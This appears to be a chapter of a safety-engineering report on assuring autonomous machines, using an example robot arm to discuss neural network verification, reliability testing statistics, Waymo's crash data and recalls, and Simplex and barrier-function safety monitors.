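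Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 verifiers from 11 teams, up from eight teams in 2025. The organisers set 3,618 problems. The first-placed tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. The competition's networks vary enormously in size:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit per problem |
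|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | Keep a controlled system stable | 275 | 6 | About 30 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | Avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | About 2 minutes |
| TinyImageNet | Classify images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Under 2 minutes |
| VGGNet16 | Classify images | 138 million | About 150,000 | 20 minutes |

A verifier solves a problem if it finds a proof or a counterexample within the time limit. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, because a problem with a large network and a tiny input region can be easier than one with a small network and a wide region. Solving a problem on a network with 138 million parameters therefore does not mean that engineers can prove any property they choose about networks of that size.

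"Verified" can also mean different things. One entrant, NNV, has a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Another, SobolBox, may report that a property holds after sampling many inputs and searching near the extremes, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. A safety case that relies on a verified network should therefore state which kind of result it has.

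Rounding causes a further problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that very slightly broke a problem's rules. According to Ladner and colleagues, one verifier could therefore prove a property while another disproved it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region, but borderline outputs can still depend on which software runs the network.

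### Why nobody can define "a person in this image"

The natural property to prove about the arm's detector is that the network reports a person for every image that contains one. To prove it, an engineer would have to define the input region, the set of all images that contain a person, in terms of pixel values. There is no agreed definition. It would have to include a crouching worker and a worker's arm sticking out from behind a pallet, under any lighting, and probably exclude a poster of a person. If engineers could write such a definition, they could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

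Researchers usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one image that a human has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same if any of the pixels become slightly brighter or darker. Luckcuck describes the aim as ensuring that the network does not classify two images differently when they look identical to a human. This is useful against small disturbances, but it does not address fault C. A picture of a crouching worker differs from one of a standing worker in thousands of pixels, and by large amounts, so it lies far outside the range of changes the proof covers. If the network already misses the crouching worker, a robustness proof around that image would only show that it still misses him when the pixels change slightly.

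One of the competition's benchmarks goes further by adding a second network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier examines the two networks together, so the input region is a range of distances and a few numbers that vary the scene. For the arm, a generator could produce images of people at distances up to 1.19 m. The proof would then cover only the people the generator can produce. A generator trained on pictures with few crouching people might never produce one, so the proof could succeed with fault C still in the detector.

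Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the requirement. "Stop if anything is within 1.19 m" refers only to distance, which a laser scanner can measure without recognising people. The arm would also stop for a trolley, which would slow production. If the arm has to distinguish people from trolleys, the evidence for its detector will have to be mostly statistical.

### Guaranteed safe AI

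*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The arm's proof is a small example, in which the world model is the loop where the person and the arm move, the specification is that the arm is never moving when contact occurs, and the verifier is the theorem prover.

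Critics object that nobody can model the physical world well enough for such a proof to mean much. The arm's model needs only a few numbers, all measurable. A household robot would need a model of children, pets, wet floors and hot oil, and anything missing from the model could injure someone despite the proof. "Harm" is also at least as hard to define as "person". Errors in the model are more dangerous when an AI system searches for the best plan, since it may choose a plan precisely because the model wrongly shows it to be safe.

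Supporters reply that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will. The model by Mitsch and colleagues includes every movement people could make up to a speed limit. Where such limits are uncertain, a model can use probabilities, and the proof then gives a maximum risk. The system can also watch for events that contradict the model and switch to a simpler, safer behaviour when it detects one.

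This reply works if a cautious model still lets the machine do its job. If the arm's model assumed people might sprint at 6 m/s, the required distance would rise from 0.89 m to 2.65 m before allowances, and workers would stop the arm far more often. For a household robot, a model that included everything a child might do could rule out almost every useful action.

Experience with simpler models partly supports both sides. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test, so even a rough model can be very useful for finding faults. But a guarantee also has to cover failures that nobody has seen yet, and the space-debris arm described earlier failed to meet requirements on real hardware that it had appeared to meet in simulation.

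Since 2024 the clearest progress has been in verifiers. AI agents have written large proofs, such as those for xv6 and lean-zip. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, took two months to build with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. World models have not advanced in the same way, and Farrell and colleagues still counted unpredictable surroundings among the main challenges in June 2026. They also describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. Its engineers verified parts of its control system and the networks that interpret its sonar. To account for uncertainties such as ocean currents, they used methods that recalculate, while the vehicle is moving, where it could go.

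The critics are right about household robots for now, but the proposal is already practical for machines like the example arm, except for the camera. The proof assumes that the program has the person's correct position, but the camera's detector, which supplies that position, cannot be formally verified because it has no formal specification.

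## What testing and operating records can show

Engineers have to judge the camera's detector by its performance. They can test it before the arm goes into service and count its failures afterwards. They can use both methods to estimate how often the machine fails, but they need a very long record without failures to support a low estimate.

### How long a machine has to run without failing

Suppose the arm's stopping function fails at a constant but unknown rate of p times an hour. The chance of getting through one hour without a failure is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. After n clean hours the team still does not know p, but it can rule out any value that would have made such a run very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5 percent:

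e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

n ≈ 3/p

The team therefore needs about 3/p hours without a failure to claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p per hour. The same rule works for trials, with p as the chance of failure per trial. "95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were p or worse, a failure-free run of this length would happen at most one time in 20.

| Highest failure rate per hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours needed | One arm running day and night | 1,000 arms working 4,000 hours a year |
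|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | PL a | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | PL b | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | PL d | 3 million | 342 years | 9 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | PL e | 30 million | 3,425 years | 7.5 years |

Showing that the example arm meets PL d would take 3 million hours of failure-free operation, or 342 machine-years. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the 2,700 hours of use that AECL claimed for the Therac-25, they would support only a claim that the failure rate was below roughly 10⁻³ an hour, which is about 11 times the highest rate PL a allows.

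These figures are minimums because they assume no failures. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4.7/p hours instead of 3/p, which is 4.7 million hours for PL d.

A large fleet shortens the wait for failures to appear, but only after the company has sold a thousand arms and a thousand workplaces have relied on them. Somebody also has to notice the failures. With fault A, the arm brakes too late on every approach but almost never touches anyone, so a log that records only injuries would show no sign of the fault.

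### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft controls must meet far stricter targets than the arm. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system at that limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

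Developers had hoped to avoid long tests by extrapolating. They test a program, repair each bug they find and record how the failure rate falls. A "reliability growth model" then predicts the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate for aircraft after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

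Machines that receive few inputs are easier to test, because a tester can skip the time between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that gets one input a day could be tested to the same target in 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. The arm's stopping function also receives few inputs. If someone approaches the arm five times an hour, there are 15 million approaches in 3 million hours, and a computer could simulate them in 17 days at a tenth of a second each.

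The shortcut assumes that each approach is unaffected by earlier ones. A tester who restarted the Therac-25's program before each trial would never have reached the 256th pass, on which the program skipped the turntable check. A person or a program also has to decide whether each of the 15 million results is correct, which Butler and Finelli expected to take longer than running the test.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or give up trying to confirm the strictest ones by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agreed that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, objects that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce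 risk if they only follow a standard. He also thinks quantification will not be practical everywhere, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour. The arm's target is just above that, where testing is expensive but possible.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing three by the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

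The figure depends on three generous assumptions. The first is that nobody dies in the 275 million miles. The second is that every mile carries the same risk, which in practice means that the software does not change and the cars drive in the same conditions as people do. The third is that the human death rate is known exactly and does not change, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

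Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered more realistic cases. If the cars had a death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, a test with a good chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, so the equivalent test for reported injuries would take 161 million miles. A company can therefore detect a reduction in injuries long before it can detect one in deaths.

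When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, has since driven more than 271 million miles without a human driver. This is consistent with their argument that nobody could collect such a record before putting the cars on sale or into service, because Waymo collected most of it while carrying paying passengers.

### Ways round the limit

Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and accelerated testing to road trials, while warning that some uncertainty would remain.

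Simulation is the easiest way to add hours of testing. The arm's program can run against a simulated person and a simulated arm thousands of times faster than on the factory floor, and nobody gets hurt when it fails. But the simulated arm behaves as the simulation's author believes the real one does. If the author enters the stopping time for an empty gripper, the simulation won't reveal fault B, however many million hours it covers.

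A scenario library is a list of situations the machine must handle, such as a person walking, running, reaching across the boundary or pushing a trolley. Engineers can rerun the whole list after every change, and if they add a scenario after each incident, they will notice if the same mistake returns. But the library contains only situations that somebody has thought of or seen. Passing every scenario does not give a failure rate, because the list does not reflect how often each situation occurs. Developers who know the list may also tune the machine to it.

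Engineers can have a computer search for failures instead of writing scenarios by hand. The search changes a scenario a little at a time and keeps any change that brings the machine closer to an accident. With fault A in the program, it might start with a person who approaches at 1.0 m/s and ends up 0.38 m from the arm. At 1.6 m/s the gap shrinks to 0.14 m. The search then has the person reach out a further 20 cm and finds a collision. This method finds faults very efficiently, but it is a poor way to show that none are left, because a search that finds nothing may have tried the wrong scenarios or been unable to vary the factor that matters, such as the load in the gripper.

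Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous situations, but it produces a failure rate. Suppose that one approach in 10,000 is by a crouching person, and that the detector misses one crouching person in 100. It then fails on one approach in a million, so testers who copied normal traffic would need about a million approaches to see one failure. If half of the test approaches are by crouching people, 10,000 tests will produce about 50 failures. Crouching is 5,000 times as common in these tests as in real life, so the testers divide the 50 failures by 5,000. This gives an estimate of 0.01 failures in 10,000 approaches, or one in a million.

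The correction depends on an accurate figure for how often people crouch. If the bench has a low shelf and people actually crouch on one approach in 100, the detector fails a hundred times as often as estimated. The testers also had to suspect that crouching might be a problem before they could test for it.

Prior evidence, such as a proof, a review or the record of a similar machine, can reduce the number of hours needed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher criticises Kalra and Paddock's method for ignoring everything known about a car except its mileage. Because no company would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, he and his colleagues calculate how much the driving adds to the company's existing confidence.

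For the arm, suppose the evidence before testing makes the team 90 percent sure that the program has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, they expect it to cause a failure every 1,000 hours on average. A faulty program would then have only a 6.7 percent chance of running for 2,700 hours without failing, so a clean run raises their confidence from 90 to 99.3 percent. But if the fault would cause a failure only every 100,000 hours, a faulty program would have a 97 percent chance of surviving the run, and their confidence would rise to just 90.2 percent. A clean run is therefore strong evidence against frequent faults but almost no evidence against rare ones, where the conclusion depends on the original 90 percent, which is a judgement. The researcher acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people had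 before.

### Why the choice of scenarios matters more than their number

In fault C, the detector misses crouching people. Suppose the team tests it on 10 million approaches, all by people standing or walking, and it detects every one. Using the 3/p rule, the team would report that it misses fewer than one person in three million. But on the factory floor, one approach in 100 is by someone crouching to pick up a dropped part, and the detector misses all of them, so its real miss rate is one in 100, about 30,000 times the reported figure.

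Another team runs only 200 approaches, but it asks a maintenance worker what people do near the bench and includes 20 crouching approaches as a result. It finds the fault by midday. The first team would have missed the fault even with a thousand times as many tests, because none of them included crouching.

The 3/p arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which the machine will work. Thomas (2016) made this point in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, after a colleague suggested that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to compare crash rates. He replied that the miles count only if they are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" that human drivers face.

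A team can apply the rule to each situation separately. To show that the detector misses fewer than one crouching person in 100, the team needs 300 crouching approaches without a miss. It would take about 30,000 approaches for 300 to occur naturally, but the team can stage them in a few days. Staged tests still miss the situations that nobody lists. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Its software made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

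### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have the largest operating record of any autonomous machine that works among the public. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance, whoever was at fault:

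| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had 58. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 15 at intersections, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48 percent, with 88 compared with an expected 169. In many of these the Waymo was probably the car in front, and its software can do less to prevent another vehicle from hitting it from behind.

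The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same cities. Waymo adjusts it for the streets its cars use most and excludes freeways. For injury crashes, Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32 percent to the police, a national estimate that may not hold in each city. This correction raises the human crash rate. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be around 74 percent lower.

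Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reports that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 percent fewer with cyclists and 96 percent fewer at intersections. The newer figures are close to these, although they cover almost five times the distance.

Deaths remain too rare to compare. The 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. The newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died when another car hit him. A method that counts every crash regardless of fault has to include this one, and one death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

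### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It put Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers.

The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count, because operators of driverless cars must report any physical contact to the federal government, while people mostly report crashes that do real damage. Waymo says that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. The IIHS researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for a person to call the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). Of these serious crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles between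 2021 and 2024. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports.

The two analyses agree almost exactly on injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes in the IIHS study and 82 percent fewer in Waymo's own, and quotes Waymo welcoming the study as confirmation of its earlier work. The results for individual cities are less consistent. ConsumerAffairs (2026) lists a crash rate 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The four cities had 64 crashes between them, so some of these figures must be based on very few crashes. Streetsblog USA suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police.

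The IIHS did its study's analysis independently, but it relied on crash reports from the companies. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

Infobae reports two other criticisms. One is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This is a fair objection to claiming that Waymo's software drives better than a careful person in a new car, but it matters less to a pedestrian, who encounters the average fleet. The other, from Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is that aggregate figures can serve as publicity and understate unusual cases, traffic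 jams and minor incidents. Events since late 2025 have strengthened his objection.

### School buses and closed lanes

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing buses that were doing this. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta documented another six. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

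Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and in December announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, which for these cars means a software update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

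Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if later updates solved the problem. But a citation requires a witness or a camera, and schools close for the summer, so seven months without one is weaker evidence of a fix than it seems. Neither statement gives the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

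The freeway problem followed a similar course. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended freeway trips and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

After Waymo made its corrections, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo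 demonstrates effective corrections.

Waymo answered that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had not yet finished the remedy. The other follows a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

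### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo also pointed out that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the school-bus violations do not contradict this. An average weights each situation by how often it occurs, and cars rarely meet a stopped school bus. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If each of the 25 documented violations in Austin and Atlanta had injured a child, the total would have been about 208 and the reduction would have fallen from 82 to 80 percent, a change too small to look unusual in the overall figure.

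Most of the violations injured nobody, so they do not appear in the injury figures. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeway failures entirely. Waymo suspended freeway service in Phoenix because of construction zones, although federal crash data listed no incident there connected with freeway construction. The Santa Monica crash of January 2026, in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school, does count, but as one crash among many.

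Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He is right about single incidents, which even a very safe fleet will have. A failure that recurs in the same situation after a fix is different evidence because it suggests a fault in the software that every car shares. While a human driver who misreads a lane closure is usually making a personal mistake, three Waymos that enter the same closure probably share a fault that would lead the rest of the fleet to enter it too.

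Regulators therefore need both the average and counts of specific failures. The average is the better guide to whether replacing human drivers with Waymos would reduce injuries, and so far it would on the city streets where Waymo operates. Counts of specific failures show whether the cars handle a particular situation safely. They are most useful alongside a count of how often the cars met that situation without failing.

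### What an update does to the record

The 3/p rule assumes that p stays the same throughout the run. A software update may change p, so the hours recorded before it may not apply to the updated machine. Counting all of those hours assumes that the update made nothing worse, while discarding them all loses evidence about the parts it did not touch. A reasonable approach is to give the earlier hours partial credit, depending on how well the team can show what the update affects.

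Waymo's fleet drove its 271 million miles over several years, using many versions of its software. It added about 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026. At that pace, a new version would have to drive for a little under four weeks, or about 14 million miles, without a serious-injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse than human drivers on that measure. The same test for deaths would take about 16 months, and Waymo will have updated the software long before then. Waymo describes its crash data as a check in hindsight. It uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and has paid outside auditors to examine parts of that case.

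Updates that repair a fault need the same caution. Reliability growth models assume that each repair works and introduces no new bug, but most of the Waymo school-bus incidents NHTSA is examining happened after the repair. To test such a fix, Waymo would have to record how its cars behave at stopped school buses, because millions of miles on other streets provide almost no evidence about whether it works.

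After the update in fault D, the arm's year of safe records is no longer evidence about its reaction time. A technician who measured the reaction time after the update would find the extra delay in an afternoon, but the new version could run for years before someone with an outstretched hand walked in fast enough to reveal it.

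## Interlocks and runtime monitors that contain software errors

An update can leave a fault in the arm's software that nobody notices for years, so the machine needs protection that works despite the fault. Engineers assume that the complex controller will sometimes be wrong and add a simpler, separate component that can stop it. This component only has to prevent one kind of accident and doesn't have to carry parts or plan movements, so it is much easier to test or prove correct. It may be an interlock, such as the Therac-20's protective circuits, or a runtime monitor, which can itself be a program.

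The FDA eventually accepted the modified Therac-25 on this principle. Leveson and Turner quote an official who wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain all the software problems had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Interlocks can have errors too. In AECL's description of the new turntable interlock, the FDA found high signals where there should have been low ones, and vice versa.

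### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of this design is the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers originally proposed it so that they could try out new controllers safely on critical systems. It has three parts:

- The untrusted controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network that nobody can verify.
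- The trusted controller is simple and can keep the machine safe from a known range of situations. It need not be able to do the job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.
- The switching rule decides which of them is in control.

The switching rule is the difficult part, because a trusted controller that takes over too late cannot prevent the accident. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the trusted controller is certain to succeed. In each control cycle:

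1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The switching module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the machine carries out the command.
4. If it is outside, the trusted controller takes over.
5. The trusted controller stays in charge until the machine is well inside the region, so that control does not flick back and forth at the edge.

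For the example arm, the trusted controller can simply be the brakes. The recoverable region is then every state in which the arm still has room to stop. Mitsch and colleagues use this condition as the invariant in their proof.

How far ahead the rule must check depends on how well the engineers' equations describe the machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. In 4,000 simulated runs, which used the same equations as the safety analysis, they reversed the steering commands for three seconds. Checking one cycle (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path.

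In fault-injection tests on the physical robot, the same rule let it stray by as much as 11.4 m. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking ten cycles ahead still allowed three violations. Looking 15 cycles ahead allowed none in 70 takeovers, and the largest deviation was 0.68 m. By the 3/p rule, 70 takeovers without a violation show only that fewer than about 4 percent would fail.

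The researchers then gave control to a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an outdoor track with a 12-cycle lookahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The trusted controller took over about once per run, for at most about a second. This shows that the arrangement can work with a learned controller, but three runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

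### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole command, whereas a control barrier function lets a filter change it only as much as necessary. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They then require

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The condition lets h fall quickly when the machine is far from danger, only slowly when it is close, and not at all when h is zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, defines safety as invariance, meaning that a machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) contains a proof of this property. In each cycle, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the controller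 proposed.

For the arm, let h = d − 0.3, where d is the distance to the person in metres, and let α(h) = 2h. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm's speed towards them must satisfy

v_r ≤ 2(d − 0.3) − 1.6

The arm may therefore move at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.6 m away and at 0.5 m/s when they are 1.35 m away, and it must stand still at 1.1 m. This is smoother than a sudden stop, but the formula is too simple for a real arm. To keep to the limit, the arm would have to slow down at 5.2 m/s² at first, but it can manage only 2.0 m/s² with a part in its gripper. If the person comes closer than 1.1 m and keeps walking, the permitted speed is negative, so the arm must back away even if there is a wall behind it.

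Engineers can include the braking distance in h, but they also have to check that a permitted command always exists. Jäger and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, along with commands that switch rapidly near the boundary, and describe finding a valid h for a complicated machine as an open problem. With disturbances, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) establishes the guarantee only for a relaxed version of the safe set. The method can still be worth the effort. Parma and colleagues used control barrier functions to build the ISO distance requirement into the robot's controller. Their simulated arm did far more work under one of their alternatives than under the conventional distance rule.

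### A scanner around the example arm

Suppose the company adds a safety-rated laser scanner at the base of the arm. It measures the distance to anything at shin height and applies the brakes whenever something comes within 1.7 m. It reacts in 0.1 s, and its signal does not pass through the arm's program.

| Fault | Program's boundary | Distance needed for a stop by the scanner | Does the scanner contain it? |
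|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing term in the formula | 1.03 m | 1.19 m | Yes |
| B: stopping time measured without a load | 1.19 m | 1.61 m | Yes, with 0.09 m to spare |
| C: detector misses a crouching person | None, because the program registers nobody | 1.19 m | Yes, because it does not use the detector |
| D: update adds 0.1 s of delay | 1.19 m | 1.19 m | Yes, because the delay is not in its signal path |

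Each of these answers depends on the scanner being separate from both the specification and the updated software. The scanner contains fault B only because whoever chose 1.7 m measured the loaded arm or left a generous margin. If they had copied 1.19 m from the specification, the scanner would have repeated the fault. If its signal went through the updated software, a loaded arm would need 1.87 m. Leveson and Turner warned of this kind of arrangement in 1993, noting that software often controlled the remaining hardware interlocks.

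In fault C, a monitor that took people's positions from the learned detector would miss the same crouching worker as the program. The scanner avoids this because it measures distance without having to recognise anyone. However, it relies on the same assumption as the program about how fast people walk. With a loaded arm and the full allowance, 1.7 m is enough for someone approaching at up to 1.75 m/s, but not for someone running.

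This protection slows production. The arm now stops for trolleys and needs about twice as much clear floor as it did with a boundary of 1.19 m. Engineers can recover some of the loss by linking the scanner's boundary to the arm's measured speed. At 0.25 m/s a loaded arm needs only 0.70 m, so the scanner could allow a slow arm to keep working until someone came within 0.75 m. The program would then have to slow the arm in time. If it failed, the scanner would stop the arm, and the error would interrupt work for a few minutes instead of injuring someone. The speed measurement would have to be as reliable as the scanner.

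### How well monitors work on robots

Simple distance monitors have worked in demonstrations. Nesti and colleagues had a neural network drive a rover through a corridor while a separate monitor checked laser measurements. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. However, the researchers report only individual runs and give no detection rate.

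Learned controllers also fail in ways that are harder to measure than distance, such as closing a gripper too early. Three recent projects tested monitors for such failures:

- Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, looked for unfamiliar camera images and for uncertainty in the robot's planned movements.
- Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, monitored activity inside the network that controlled the robot.
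- Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, trained a separate AI model that received only the task instruction and camera images.

| Monitor | Setting | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, both signs required | Five tasks, two of them on real robots | 91% | 35% of successful runs |
| Römer and colleagues, either sign sufficient | The same tasks | 100% | 95% of successful runs |
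| Ahmed and colleagues | Four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% of successful runs |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Real robot placing a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 13% of successful runs (one run) |
| Ajith and colleagues | Simulated sorting of tools | 11 of 12 | None in 40 trials |
| Ajith and colleagues | Real robot packing reels | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials |

For the first two monitors, a "failure" is an attempt in which the robot did not complete its task. Ajith and colleagues instead counted errors during a run, and their robots recovered from most of them and finished. Neither count is evidence about injuries, and the tasks differ too much to rank the monitors. The results do show how much harder detection can be on real equipment. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop in their results to short recordings, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it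 went wrong. That may be right, but a factory monitor would also have to act within a short time.

None of these monitors could replace the scanner. The reel-packing monitor missed one failure in six. If the arm's stopping function missed people at that rate, and people approached five times an hour, it would fail almost once an hour, nearly a million times the highest rate PL d allows. The reel-packing monitor takes about 0.2 s for each check, which is quick enough to notice a dropped reel but would considerably lengthen the arm's stopping distance. Such monitors are more useful as an additional layer that catches failures the distance rule does not cover.

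### Shared sensors, chips and power

A separate monitor is much less useful if it depends on the same parts as the controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces this risk. In the rover, the monitor and the neural network used the same laser measurements, so both would have missed an obstacle that the laser failed to detect.

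The monitor and the network also ran on one chip. Nesti and colleagues separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer's processors and memory between two operating systems. This protects the monitor if the network's software crashes or an attacker takes it over, but not if the chip breaks. Using two computers would remove that weakness, but the added weight and power use may be too much for a small robot.

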